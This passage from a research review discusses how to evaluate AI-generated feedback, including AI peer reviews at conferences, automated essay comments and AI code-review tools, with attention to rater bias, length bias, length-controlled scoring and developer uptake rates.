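Respondents rated their agreement with a series of statements on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, AI reviews scored better than human reviews on six of the nine criteria. The largest gaps were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61), and suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54) and the research design (0.49). AI reviews also scored 0.48 higher for thoroughness. They scored worse on the other three criteria, as respondents thought them more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), contain technical errors (0.22), and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

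The differences were consistently larger among authors than among committee members. Committee members also answered questions that dealt more directly with what the AI found. Among them, 46.6% agreed that the AI review raised concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 21.3% disagreed. But 49.4% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

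Respondents seem to have noticed roughly where the AAAI-26 system was strong and weak. It caught far more of the planted errors in correctness than of those in significance, and the most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI reviews judged novelty and importance badly. This is some evidence that ratings are more useful when the questions are specific, although it concerns averages over thousands of responses, not any one person's judgment.

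The complaint about minor issues seems to conflict with the results of Kim and colleagues, whose experts judged AI criticisms significant more often than human ones. The AI reviews in that study were limited to five points, which probably explains much of the difference, since many respondents found the AAAI-26 reviews too long.

### Who answered, and what they could see

The respondents chose to take part, and authors sent in only one response about an AI review for every forty papers. People who were very pleased or very angry may have been more likely to answer than people who were indifferent. The AI reviews were also labeled as AI, so respondents could rate them higher or lower for that reason. 57.8% of respondents said they had expected the AI reviews to be useful, and 16.8% said they had not.

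The survey provides very little evidence about supervisors' views. Senior committee members and area chairs, who recommend which papers to accept, gave 129 of the responses about AI reviews. Only 12 of those came from area chairs, and even the full set of 25 area-chair responses is too small to support any conclusion about that group. The figures Biswas and colleagues give for committee members mostly reflect the opinions of reviewers, who were rating AI that does their own job.

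The overall averages also combine authors and committee members in different proportions for AI and human reviews, which can distort the comparison. Authors supplied 29% of the responses about AI reviews but 65% of those about human reviews. Suppose that authors gave every review a 0 and committee members gave every review a 1. AI reviews would then average 0.71 and human reviews 0.35, a difference of 0.36 points, even though neither group preferred one kind of review to the other. The real error may be smaller, and it may not favour AI. The separate averages for each group are safer to use, and they show the stronger preference among authors.

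That stronger preference may have arisen because the human reviews at AAAI-26 recommended a decision and the AI reviews did not. If AAAI authors behave like the NeurIPS authors, they gave lower ratings to human reviews that recommended rejection, and they had no such reason to mark down the AI reviews. This is an inference that Biswas and colleagues did not test.

The effect could be as large as the overall gap in thoroughness. At NeurIPS, the verdict changed authors' agreement with statements about a review by around one point on the same −2 to 2 scale. If half of the human reviews at AAAI were unfavourable, and authors treated a review without a verdict like a favourable one, the human average would fall about half a point behind for this reason alone. If authors instead treated such a review as halfway between favourable and unfavourable, there would be no effect.

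The missing verdicts probably don't explain the whole preference for the AI reviews. Committee members, who had no paper at stake, also preferred the AI reviews on many points, though less strongly, and authors of both accepted and rejected papers rated the AI reviews more thorough. But the missing verdicts could explain much of the difference between authors and committee members. A conference could test this by hiding the recommendations in a random half of the human reviews until the authors have rated them.

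### What recipients can see that others miss

It would be foolish to ignore authors just because they dislike rejection. They know their own work better than anyone else, so they are particularly well placed to recognise a comment based on a misreading. An author can see at once that a reviewer has misread an equation, while an outside expert might need an hour to work out what the equation means.

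In *To Trust or Not to Trust*, Leblanc and Picek (2026) added a labelled AI review to the human reviews at two computer science venues: LifeCLEF, where teams compete to build systems for identifying species, and CVWW, a computer vision workshop. One author reported that the AI had misread three equations and based much of its list of "major weaknesses" on the mistake. Another objected to the AI's comment that their system's performance came mostly from combining many models, because several of the single models would have placed in the top five on their own. A third had to explain that the data the AI suggested using was unavailable, as they had already written in the paper.

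Authors also noticed when the AI applied the wrong standards. At LifeCLEF, it often treated a short report on a competition entry as a full research article and demanded new methods or wider tests. At CVWW, authors thought it was judging a regional workshop by the standards of a top conference, which the prompt had told it to do. Experts in Kim and colleagues' study made similar complaints about norms in their fields, so authors and experts can agree about this sort of fault.

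Of the 56 respondents, 83.9% found the AI reviews useful and 82.1% used at least some of the suggestions in the final version. Asking only about usefulness would not have shown that more than half trusted the AI reviews less than the human reviews, about half reported minor inaccuracies, and 16.1% reported comments that were clearly incorrect, misleading or irrelevant.

These authors appear more sceptical of AI than those at AAAI-26, and the verdicts may again be part of the reason. Most of the respondents had had their papers accepted, so their human reviews were probably favourable. The AI could be harsher. One CVWW author reported two accepts and a weak accept from the human reviewers, but an average of weak reject from the AI. At AAAI-26, human reviewers delivered the bad news and the AI gave no verdict. But the two studies also differ in their models, prompts and kinds of paper, and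 LifeCLEF used GPT-4o, which is now very old. With 56 responses, this explanation is only a suggestion worth testing.

Recipients can't be expected to notice a fault that the feedback fails to mention. An author who knew about the faulty test in the reading-programme paper would have fixed it before submitting, so a review that misses it gives the author no reason to lower the rating. Recipients can therefore help to measure an assistant's precision, but are of little use for measuring its recall.

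Even on precision, an evaluator shouldn't take an author's word for everything, because authors have an interest in calling criticisms false. Anyone can check an author's claim that a supposedly missing figure is on page six, but a statistician should check the claim that the reading-programme paper's statistical test is fine. Asking recipients for a reason whenever they reject a comment would help, because a reason is much easier to check than a low score.

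### Students and teachers on the same comments

*How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues, 2026) directly compares how recipients and experts judged the same AI comments on essays. The study gave automated grammar feedback to nearly 2,000 university students learning English, who submitted more than 20,000 drafts. Students could like or dislike each comment, and four experienced English teachers were hired to rate 581 of the comments. These teachers were not responsible for the students, so they count here as outside experts, not supervisors.

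Teachers' and students' opinions of individual comments were barely related. Teachers rated the comments that students liked 4.12 out of 5 on average and those that students disliked 3.83, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the two groups' ratings measure different things.

That may be right, but the data are also consistent with the students' and teachers' ratings being poor measurements of the same thing. Students pressed dislike only 45 times in the entire study, so few that a real connection between the ratings could easily go undetected. About half of the students never opened the feedback, and the teachers agreed only moderately with each other on overall quality.

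Comparing the systems is more informative. One of the three filled in fixed templates, and the other two used GPT-4o to write the comments. In a sample balanced across the systems, teachers found that only 28% of the template comments explained what was wrong and why, compared with 98% or more for the other two systems. They gave the template system an average rating of 3.14 and the others 4.51 and 4.36. Students' reactions differed much less. They liked 90.0% of the template comments they reacted to, compared with 95.2% and 93.1% for the other two systems.

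The students' reactions ranked the worst system last, but they barely reflected a fault that the teachers considered serious. Students who explained a dislike always said that the comment was factually wrong or highlighted the wrong words, and none complained that an explanation was missing. Like the authors, they noticed false statements more readily than omissions, although a like button doesn't show how many students noticed an omission and didn't care.

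The groups sometimes agree. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) describes a trial in which university teaching assistants had AI help in writing feedback. They gave more and longer feedback, but students found it no less useful and experts saw no drop in quality. Students said in interviews that they had difficulty telling which feedback involved AI, so the label probably influenced them less than at AAAI-26. Since neither group saw a difference, the trial doesn't help us decide which would notice a real one.

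### Outside experts, and a test for all three groups

The main argument for using outside experts is that they have neither a paper nor a workload at stake. Their ratings still depend on how the evaluator asks. In Kim and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 clearly beat the best human reviewer of each paper when scientists judged its criticisms one at a time. When the same scientists gave an overall opinion of the reviews, they considered GPT-5.2's at least as good as the best human one in only 48.6% of cases.

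There are several possible reasons. The best human reviewers made more points, which scientists may value when judging a whole review. A few false criticisms may spoil an otherwise good review. Some scientists may also have hesitated to rank a machine above a respected colleague. The NeurIPS evaluators were no more consistent. Goldberg and colleagues found that, excluding ties, two evaluators who had rated the same two reviews ranked them in opposite orders about 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

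No published study seems to have had recipients, supervisors and outside experts all rate the same AI feedback and then compared their ratings with a known standard. Callaham had a known standard, but only editors gave ratings, and the reviews were human. The NeurIPS study had all three groups but no known standard. AAAI-26 had both planted errors and ratings of AI reviews, but for different sets of papers. The University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026) describes a survey that covers both the usefulness and the factual accuracy of AI reviews, but it too relies on participants' opinions.

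The gap exists partly because a researcher can't plant an error in an author's own paper and then ask for an honest reaction, since the author will recognise that the error is not theirs. The researcher can instead start with a real fault. In the reading-programme paper, independent statisticians would first confirm that the test is wrong. The researcher would then prepare four versions of one AI review. Two point out the faulty test, and the other two have a trivial comment of the same length in its place. One version of each kind recommends acceptance and the other rejection. Each rater sees one version, chosen at random.

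Over many such papers, the authors' average ratings on a seven-point scale might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Recommends acceptance | Recommends rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Points out the fault | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Misses the fault | 5.2 | 3.8 |

Finding the fault raises the rating by 0.4 in the first column and 0.2 in the second, an average of 0.3. A favourable verdict raises it by 1.6 in the first row and 1.4 in the second, an average of 1.5. The verdict would therefore affect these authors' ratings five times as much as finding the fault, which is the most important fact about their paper. The researcher could make the same calculation for editors and outside experts. The best judge of this kind of feedback would be the group whose ratings rise most when the fault is found and least when the verdict is favourable.

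The researcher would have to tell every author about the fault as soon as the ratings were in, since it would be wrong to let someone publish a false result for the sake of an experiment. The researcher could then ask the authors for a second rating. Some who gave the critical review a 4 on the day they received it might give it a 6 after rerunning the test.

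## Separating thoroughness from length

All four reviews in that experiment need to be the same length because people tend to rate longer reviews higher even when the extra words add nothing. The best evidence for this *length bias* comes from a randomised trial that Goldberg and colleagues ran alongside their larger study of reviews at NeurIPS 2022.

### The padded-review trial

The researchers chose ten papers, picked one review of each at random, and wrote a longer version that was no better. They turned the headings of the review form into introductory sentences, repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract, and wrote out the reviewer's answers to multiple-choice questions. In one review, "Training efficiency" became "The second con in my opinion is regarding the training efficiency." The average length rose from 268 to 755 words.

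The 458 evaluators knew the field but had not handled the papers. Each received one paper with, at random, either the original review or the padded one, and did not know that the researchers were interested in length. On the seven-point scale, the original reviews averaged 3.73 and the padded ones 4.29. The difference of 0.56 is about two-fifths of the 1.41 points by which authors in the larger study preferred favourable reviews.

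Evaluators also rated the padded reviews higher on every separate criterion:

| Criterion | Scale | Gain from padding |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 1 to 7 | 0.56 |
| Coverage of everything required | −2 to 2 | 0.83 |
| Constructiveness | −2 to 2 | 0.37 |
| Support for the criticisms | −2 to 2 | 0.31 |
| Understanding of the paper | −2 to 2 | 0.25 |

The gain was largest for coverage, the criterion closest to thoroughness, although the padded reviews covered nothing new. The evaluation form may have contributed to this, because it described a review with good coverage as one that comments on the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, and part of the padding was written-out multiple-choice answers on such matters. Evaluators looking for these comments would have found them more easily in the padded version, so plain repetition might have had a smaller effect.

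Of the evaluators, 334 had served as reviewers and 124 as meta-reviewers, all on papers other than the ones they rated. Padding raised the reviewers' ratings by 0.58 points and the meta-reviewers' by 0.39, but the uncertainty is too large to tell whether meta-reviewers are less affected by it. Both groups took part as outside experts, so having no stake in a paper evidently doesn't protect people from length bias.

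The trial can't show whether recipients share the bias, because Goldberg and colleagues could not use anyone who had already seen the original reviews, so no evaluator was judging a review of their own paper. Authors might be harder to fool, since they would recognise their own abstract, or they might be more grateful for signs of effort. At the computer vision conference CVPR in 2012, authors tended to find longer reviews slightly more helpful, but Goldberg and colleagues point out that those reviews may actually have been better.

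The trial also used only human reviews and padded them rather clumsily. An AI assistant might instead pad its reviews with minor suggestions and caveats, which could impress raters more or annoy them sooner. Nothing depended on the ratings, so the evaluators may have read less carefully than an editor with a decision to make.

### Longer reviews and later citations

Longer reviews can also contain more substance, since describing six faults takes more words than describing one. Some evidence links long reports to better papers. Maddi and Miotti (2024), in *On The Peer Review Reports*, compared the length of one reviewer's report on each of 57,482 published papers with the citations the paper later received. They adjusted for the journal's impact factor, field, year, funding, international collaboration and open access. Papers with reports of 947 words or more had significantly more citations,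 but below that length they found no significant link. Only about one report in ten was that long, and the median was 302 words.

The threshold depends on the analysis. *On the peer review reports* (Maddi and Miotti, 2023), an earlier study of largely the same data, excluded reports under 200 words, where length had no connection with citations, and found a positive link between length and citations in eight of nine models.

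Neither analysis shows that long reports improve papers. Reviewers chose which reports to list on Publons, the website that supplied the data, and may have listed their best ones. The data cover only published papers, and for most of them only one report was available. Maddi and Miotti also acknowledge that papers that were already good could have attracted longer reports.

The padded-review trial is compatible with longer reports improving papers. Maddi and Miotti compared reports by different people on different papers, where longer reports usually make more points. Goldberg and colleagues compared two versions of the same report, one of which was lengthened without adding any points. Raters who treat length as a sign of effort will often be right about human reviewers, who seldom write another 500 words for no reason, but they will be wrong whenever the extra words are filler.

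That shortcut probably works less well for AI assistants, because they can write more with almost no extra effort. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) gives average lengths for reviews at ICLR, another machine-learning conference. Reviews that people wrote, with or without AI help, averaged 424 words, and reviews written entirely by AI averaged 507. Reviews from an AI agent that the researchers told to use a detailed format averaged 1,341 words.

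### Thorough and too long at AAAI-26

The AI reviews at AAAI-26 had a 0.48-point lead for thoroughness but also drew complaints that they overemphasised minor issues. Biswas and colleagues found a similar mix of praise and criticism in the 320 written comments they analysed. Breadth and thoroughness was one of the five most common themes of praise, while the five most common complaints included nitpicking and "Excessive Verbosity and Cognitive Overload", meaning that the reviews took too much work to read. One author called the AI review impressively thorough but complained that it sometimes read like an exhaustive checklist, with no sense of which problems mattered most.

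These opinions are consistent. A review with thirty correct points is thorough, but if only three of them are serious, the reader has to find those three.

Length bias could account for the AI reviews' entire 0.48-point lead in thoroughness at AAAI-26. In the padded-review trial, filler added 0.83 points, on the same −2 to 2 scale, to agreement that a review covered everything required. But the two surveys worded their statements differently, and AAAI-26 didn't test padded or shortened versions of its reviews, so nobody knows how much of the 0.48 came from length. Length explains the AI reviews' 0.67-point lead in identifying technical errors less convincingly, because padding raised the ratings for understanding and support by only about 0.3.

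The complaints about verbosity also suggest that length stops helping at some point. The longest padded reviews at NeurIPS were only about 850 words, so the trial didn't test how people rate a 2,000-word review.

### What a lead of 0.3 points is worth

Suppose raters score feedback from two assistants on a seven-point scale. The first assistant writes 800 words and scores 4.6, while the second writes 300 words and scores 4.3.

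At NeurIPS, 487 words of padding were worth 0.56 points. At the same rate, 500 words would be worth:

0.56 × 500 ÷ 487 ≈ 0.57 points

Length alone could therefore account for more than the first assistant's whole lead. Subtracting 0.57 from its score gives 4.03, which puts the second assistant ahead by 0.27.

This calculation assumes that every extra word is worth the same amount, which the trial can't confirm because it compared only two versions of each review. Assuming instead that each doubling of length is worth the same amount is just as reasonable and gives 0.53 points, so the choice of assumption makes little difference here. It matters much more for very long reviews. At ICLR, where the averages were 1,341 and 424 words, the first assumption gives an advantage of 1.05 points and the second gives 0.62.

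The adjustment also wrongly penalises real content. The trial measured the effect of filler, but the first assistant may have used its extra 500 words to explain two more serious faults. Subtracting 0.57 points treats that explanation like a copied abstract. A fairer method would be to have someone mark the filler and adjust only for that. If 200 of the extra words are repetition, the deduction is 0.23, and the first assistant still leads by 0.07.

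So a lead of 0.3 is no evidence that the longer feedback is better, but the evaluator can't conclude that the shorter feedback is better either. The calculation also uses a figure from machine-learning researchers reading human reviews, which may be quite wrong for students or programmers.

### Testing one's own raters

An evaluator can replace the borrowed figure by repeating the trial with the assistant's own feedback and the people who will rate it. Someone writes a second version of each piece of feedback that makes the same points in more words, and a colleague lists the points in both versions to check that they match. Each rater then sees one version at random. The difference between the two versions' average ratings is these raters' length bias for this kind of feedback. If the ratings vary about as much as they did at NeurIPS, about a hundred ratings of each version would usually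 be enough to detect a half-point bias.

AI feedback is often long already, so it may make more sense to test a shortened version than a padded one. If raters score a 300-word version as highly as the 800-word original, the extra 500 words did not raise the score. If they score it lower, the evaluator should ask them what the shorter version lacked, since an explanation that an expert considers filler may help a first-year student.

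A researcher can easily run this test on recipients too, by giving half the authors a padded review. It would show whether authors share the bias, and would require little more than a few minutes of reading.

### Comparing feedback of similar length

The simplest correction is to compare only feedback of about equal length, as Goldberg and colleagues did when they measured outcome bias. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* to test a language model that rates reviews. For each of 35 papers, a model wrote two reviews of about 250 words each. One centred on a specific, checkable problem and the other on superficial requests. The rating model scored the first review higher in 33 of the 35 pairs.

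That is encouraging, because it means the judge was responding to something other than length. But models from the same family wrote and rated the reviews, and the judge had no access to the papers, so it could assess whether a criticism looked serious but not whether it was true. An evaluator could repeat the test with human raters and with faults that experts have confirmed.

Matching reviews by length fails when too few are similar in length. In the ICLR data, human and AI-written reviews overlapped in length from roughly 261 to 672 words, while the AI agent's reviews averaged twice the upper limit. An evaluator could ask the agent for shorter reviews, but would then be testing a different product from the one people use.

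### Adjusting the scores statistically

When matching isn't possible, a statistical model can estimate what the ratings would have been at equal length. The best-known example comes from AlpacaEval, a test of general chatbots. A chatbot and a baseline model answer the same 805 requests, and a language model judges which answer in each pair is better. The chatbot's score is its *win rate*, the percentage of comparisons it wins.

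Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily length could distort this score. When they told the baseline model to be concise, it won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers. When they told it to give as much detail as possible, it won 64.3%. To correct for this, they fitted a model of the following form to the judge's choices:

log-odds of winning = difference between the chatbots + length effect + effect of the particular request

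Log-odds express a probability on a scale where separate influences can be added together and zero means an even chance. The length effect flattens out, so the first few hundred extra words count for more than the next few hundred. After estimating the three parts, Dubois and colleagues set the length effect to zero and recalculated the win rate. The baseline model's range shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also brought the chatbot ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98.

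However, the correction can remove credit for real improvements. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), the researchers examined concise, detailed and improved answers from GPT-4. People compared each set with the usual AlpacaEval answers and then with answers of similar length:

| GPT-4's answers | People's win rate, usual comparison | People's win rate, similar lengths | Length-controlled score |
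|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 29.6% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% | 54.1% |
| Improved | 66.7% | 58.9% | 49.4% |

The length-controlled score differs from people's usual choices by as much as 24 points, but it is meant to estimate what they would choose at equal length. The third column is therefore a fairer standard, and there the errors are 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points. The 9.5-point error is the most worrying, because people preferred the improved answers even at similar lengths, yet the correction made those answers look no better than the baseline. An AI reviewer that writes more because it has found more could lose credit in the same way.

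The method has since spread to human votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added length and formatting to the model that ranks chatbots from people's votes, and found that length had the largest effect. Some small models fell in the ranking and some larger ones rose. They warned that long answers may also be better, and said that separating length from quality would require randomised trials. Arena's *sentiment control* later added emoji and emotional tone to the correction, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that also adjusts for loading time.

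The size of the correction differs from task to task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company noticed in August 2025 that style affected votes on search answers and ordinary chat differently, and went back to uncorrected scores for search while it studied the difference. An evaluator should expect the effect of length to vary at least as much between essays, code and research papers, and estimate it separately for each.

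*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that length-controlled win rates can be wrong unless every model has produced both some long and some short answers. If all the AI reviews have over 1,000 words and all the human ones under 500, the statistical model can only extrapolate how people would rate a short AI review. The paper suggests prompting for shorter or longer answers to fill the gap.

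Chen and colleagues had a related difficulty when they compared AI and human reviews. Their judge scored 101 AI reviews higher for reasoning than 1,155 human reviews, by an average of 0.65 points on a five-point scale. Adjusting for length and venue reduced the gap to 0.17, which is good evidence that length affects the judge's scores. The remaining gap is poor evidence that AI reviews are better at equal length, because all the AI reviews came from one public showcase and all the human reviews came from three conferences. No adjustment can separate the effect of AI from the effect of where the reviews came from. The AI reviews also concerned different papers and may have been the showcase's best examples.

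### Fewer comments, judged one at a time

An evaluator can limit the feedback, for example to five comments, instead of correcting the ratings. This forces the assistant to choose which points to raise, as many AAAI-26 respondents wanted.

Limiting the number of comments does not limit their length. Kim and colleagues allowed their AI reviewers five points per paper, and the reviewers made 4.2 on average, but each point came with quotations and an explanation of each quotation. One example runs to more than 300 words, while two points by a human reviewer of the same paper take about 40 and 60. Four AI points of that length would make a review of over 1,200 words, so raters could still reward it for being long. An evaluator who wants to remove length bias has to limit words as well.

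A limit also doesn't ensure that the assistant keeps the right comments. Even when limited to five points, the AI reviewers in that study often treated minor issues as major, which was one of the three main sources of their incorrect criticisms. Biswas and colleagues think tighter length limits would easily fix the verbosity at AAAI-26. Such limits would certainly save reading time, but the final reviews already omitted some faults that an earlier stage of the system had found, and a stricter limit could cause more omissions. The evaluator should rerun the planted-error test after shortening the feedback to see which faults it no longer mentions.

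Item-level rating deals with the problem more directly because nobody rates the review as a whole. For the reading-programme paper, an expert would probably mark the eleven suggestions in the long review as correct but of marginal significance at best, and the short review's criticism of the faulty test as correct and significant. Only the short review would then contain a significant criticism, but the long one would still win by eleven to one if the evaluator added up correct comments. The evaluator should therefore count significant criticisms separately and count a repeated criticism only once.

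Individual comments can be padded too. In the NeurIPS trial, the criticisms stayed the same while the sentences around them grew. An evaluator could have an assistant or colleague cut each comment down to the fault and the evidence for it before the experts see it. This would also help hide whether a person or an AI wrote the comment. Cutting comments this way suits reviews of research papers better than feedback on essays, because a student may need the longer explanation to understand what went wrong.

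## Counting what developers do with AI code reviews

Uptake looks more objective than a rating, because a programmer who rewrites a function after reading a comment has done more than call the comment helpful. It is also convenient to study in code review. On GitHub, a programmer proposes a change as a *pull request*, reviewers comment on it, and the site stores the edits, replies and clicks that follow until someone merges the change into the project or abandons it. Researchers can study thousands of these records without asking anyone for an opinion.

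The published share of AI review comments that developers act on ranges from about 1% to 73%, depending on the tool and on what counts as acting on a comment.

### Edits, replies and clicks

In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) checked whether developers edited their code in response to review comments. They studied 4,486 comments by four AI tools on merged pull requests, and 1,166 comments by people in the same projects. For each comment, they compared the file the commenter saw with the version that was merged. They used one language model to determine whether the comment contained a specific suggestion, and another to determine whether later edits carried it out. If nobody edited the file again, they counted the comment as not addressed. On 150 comments that people also labelled, the models' output on whether a valid suggestion had led to a change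 matched those labels about 91.5% of the time.

By this measure, 60.0% of the human comments led to changes. The best AI tool, an early one from CodeRabbit, reached 19.2%, and the other three reached 6.5%, 4.2% and 0.9%. In their discussion, Sun and colleagues describe these as percentages of "valid" comments, meaning those with a specific suggestion, but in their results table they are percentages of all comments. Among valid comments only, the rates work out to about 75% for people and 1% to 25% for the tools.

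Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, read replies instead. They collected 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit's current product that had received a reply from a developer, and used GPT-5.1 to sort the replies. A reply counted as acceptance if the developer had fixed the problem or meant to, and as discussion if the developer called in a colleague. Everything else was a rejection. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, discussed 7.3% and rejected 56.3%, for these reasons:

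| Reason for rejecting the comment | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| False alarm: the fault did not exist | 43.3% |
| The developer had chosen the weaker solution on purpose | 23.7% |
| The developer preferred another way of writing it | 18.3% |
| The suggestion went beyond the purpose of the change | 10.0% |
| Someone had already fixed the problem or was dealing with it | 4.7% |

In one false alarm, CodeRabbit warned that a program would keep requesting new pages forever. The developer replied that the server signals when there are no more pages. In another case, CodeRabbit recommended error handling, and the developer replied that the code was a prototype and intentionally had none.

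*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people working on a pull request marked the threads of AI review comments as resolved. The study covered 54,713 AI comments in 341 mainly Python projects. The rate was 72.9% for GitHub's Copilot and, among other coding assistants, 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for Codex.

### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | Comments included | What counts as uptake | Rate for AI comments |
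|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | English comments on merged changes | A later edit carries out the suggestion | 0.9% to 19.2% |
| Lin and colleagues | Only comments with a reply | The reply reports or promises action | 36.4% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | All comments by three assistants | Someone marks the thread as resolved | 54.8% to 72.9% |

Much of the difference comes from what each team counted. Of 332,693 CodeRabbit comments, Lin and colleagues excluded the more than 90% that got no reply. The true acceptance rate could be anywhere from 3.4%, if developers ignored all of those comments, to 94%, if they made every suggested change without replying. Neither extreme is likely, but the 36.4% covers only comments that got a reply. Developers may be more inclined to reply when they want to explain a refusal than when they have fixed the problem, in which case 36.4% is too low.

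A click on "resolved" is weak evidence that a developer accepted the AI's comment. The developer may have fixed the problem, decided there was no problem, or just wanted to clear the page. GitHub also lets a project require that every thread be resolved before a merge. Some developers fix the problem and never click. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions in unresolved threads and found that the developer had accepted the AI's comment in 114 of them.

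The tools also differ in age and design. Those in Sun and colleagues' analysis ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both very old now. Programmers addressed 5.5% of one tool's valid comments when it ran on GPT-3.5 and 16.4% when it ran on GPT-4. The two tools that commented on particular lines did better than the two that commented on whole files, where the programmer had to work out which lines the comment was about. The weaker tools often commented that they could not suggest more without further context. Lin and colleagues found that CodeRabbit's acceptance rate rose by about half a percentage point a month between September 2023 and September 2025. All these rates are a poor guide to the assistants of late 2026.

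The gap between people and AI may partly reflect things other than the quality of their comments. A human reviewer can often withhold approval until the author responds, which most authors will take more seriously than a comment from a program that can't block anything. Timing may matter too. Only 8% of the files that people commented on never changed again before the merge, compared with 52% for the AI tools that commented on lines and 87% for those that commented on files. Some of that difference is surely because people made better comments, but most of the tools ran automatically, so some AI comments may have arrived after the work was finished. In the most widely used tool, valid comments led to changes 12.8% of the time when a developer had asked for the review and 6.8% when it ran automatically.

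Sun and colleagues describe an exchange that shows how the choice of measure can reverse a result. An AI reviewer wanted a test to check that a set of measurements still started and ended at exactly the same times after a program had thinned it out. An experienced developer refused, saying first that the check was unnecessary and then that rounding would make it fail. The AI proposed a version that tolerated small differences, and the developer adopted it. The exchange counts as a success when measured by later edits, but it would count as a rejection if measured by the developer's first reply.

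### The experience of the programmer

Experienced programmers act on a smaller share of AI comments. Sun and colleagues measured experience by how many sets of edits a programmer had already contributed to the project. Programmers with up to 124 addressed 16.1% of the valid AI comments they received, while those with more than 1,013 addressed 3.3%. The more experienced group also addressed a smaller share of comments from people, but that drop was proportionally much smaller, from about 80% to 61%, and the 61% is based on only 28 comments.

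Cynthia and colleagues seem to find the opposite. They report that "core" developers, the most active fifth of each project's contributors, accounted for 78.1% of the resolved Copilot comments on which the author had clicked the button. However, this figure doesn't show how often core developers resolve the comments they get. People who write most of the changes will receive most of the comments, and could easily account for most of the resolved ones even if they are harder to please.

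The 470 discussions are more informative. Core developers replied that the code was intentional in 29% of theirs, compared with 17% for less active contributors. The less active contributors accepted the AI's comment more often (32% against 19%), but also called it incorrect more often (19% against 11%). Nobody had marked any of these threads as resolved, so the percentages don't describe AI comments in general. They suggest that experienced developers reject many comments because they know why the code looks as it does. The counts don't show whether these developers also dismiss good comments out of overconfidence.

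An evaluator should report uptake separately for newcomers and veterans. Otherwise an assistant could appear to get worse just because a company installed it in a project with more senior staff.

### Easy comments, ignored comments and wrong ones

Uptake gives trivial and serious comments equal weight, which matters in code review too because programmers readily act on the trivial ones. In Cynthia and colleagues' data, developers acted on 83.7% of the 653 comments that had no explanation, compared with about 71% of all comments. Nearly nine in ten of those 653 concerned surface matters such as documentation, layout and names, which developers seem willing to correct without being given a reason.

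Ready-made code has a similar effect. Developers acted on 75.5% of comments that included a replacement they could apply directly on GitHub, and on 64.6% of the rest. Sun and colleagues found a larger difference for their older tools. Of the valid comments that were more than half code, 23.2% led to changes, compared with 4.2% of those with no code. Supplying the fix helps the programmer, but it is easiest to do when the fault is small. A company that judged its assistant by how often developers act on its comments would therefore have a reason to make it concentrate on small faults.

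Developers also reject correct comments. In 42.0% of the rejections they classified, Lin and colleagues considered the suggestion technically valid but out of line with what the developer wanted. Rejection rates can therefore hide differences in accuracy. Developers rejected comments about how easy the code will be to maintain about as often as comments about whether it works (56.7% and 56.2%), even though the maintenance comments were more often right. Developers rejected 25.1% of the maintenance comments as invalid, compared with 35.1% of the comments about whether the code works.

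Developers sometimes postpone acting on valid comments because of their schedules. In 25 of the 470 discussions that Cynthia and colleagues read, the developer put the suggestion off, in most cases without saying until when. Some of those developers may have come back to it, but that wouldn't show up in a study that stops at the merge.

The most worrying case is a wrong comment that somebody follows, because all three studies above would count the resulting change as a success. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more. One interviewee described AI comments that made no sense but sounded plausible, so people changed the code to follow them and introduced new problems. This is one person's account and doesn't show how often it happens.

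Uptake may not reflect a person's judgment. Several of Newman and colleagues' interviewees complained of developers who passed review comments straight to the AI that had written the code. If that AI makes the edit and the developer clicks "resolved", the count shows only that one model acted on another's comment. Cynthia and colleagues removed comments that an AI agent had resolved by itself, about 3% of the total, before analysing which comments were useful, but they could not identify cases where a person clicked without reading.

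A company ultimately wants to know whether the accepted comments prevented bugs. None of these studies followed the code after the merge, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not capture how much a change mattered. A company with its own bug reports could test this fairly directly by switching the assistant off for a random half of its pull requests and counting the bugs that later turn up in each half. It could then check whether the teams with the highest uptake also gained the most from it.

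### When a person filters the comments first

Many AI comments reach the code's author only after a human reviewer has checked them. Newman and colleagues asked 996 developers how they used AI when reviewing (they could choose more than one answer). Of these developers, 46% had AI draft comments and posted only some of them, 39% edited the drafts before posting, 23% let the AI post by itself, and 13% posted its comments by hand without changing them.

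Reviewers also deal with comments that an AI has already posted. Among 1,202 developers who answered this question, 89% had checked whether such comments were valid or relevant, 56% had dismissed or flagged unhelpful ones, and 51% had endorsed or expanded on useful ones. Some interviewees avoided automatic posting, or added a note that they had read the code themselves, because authors tended to assume that nobody had read it.

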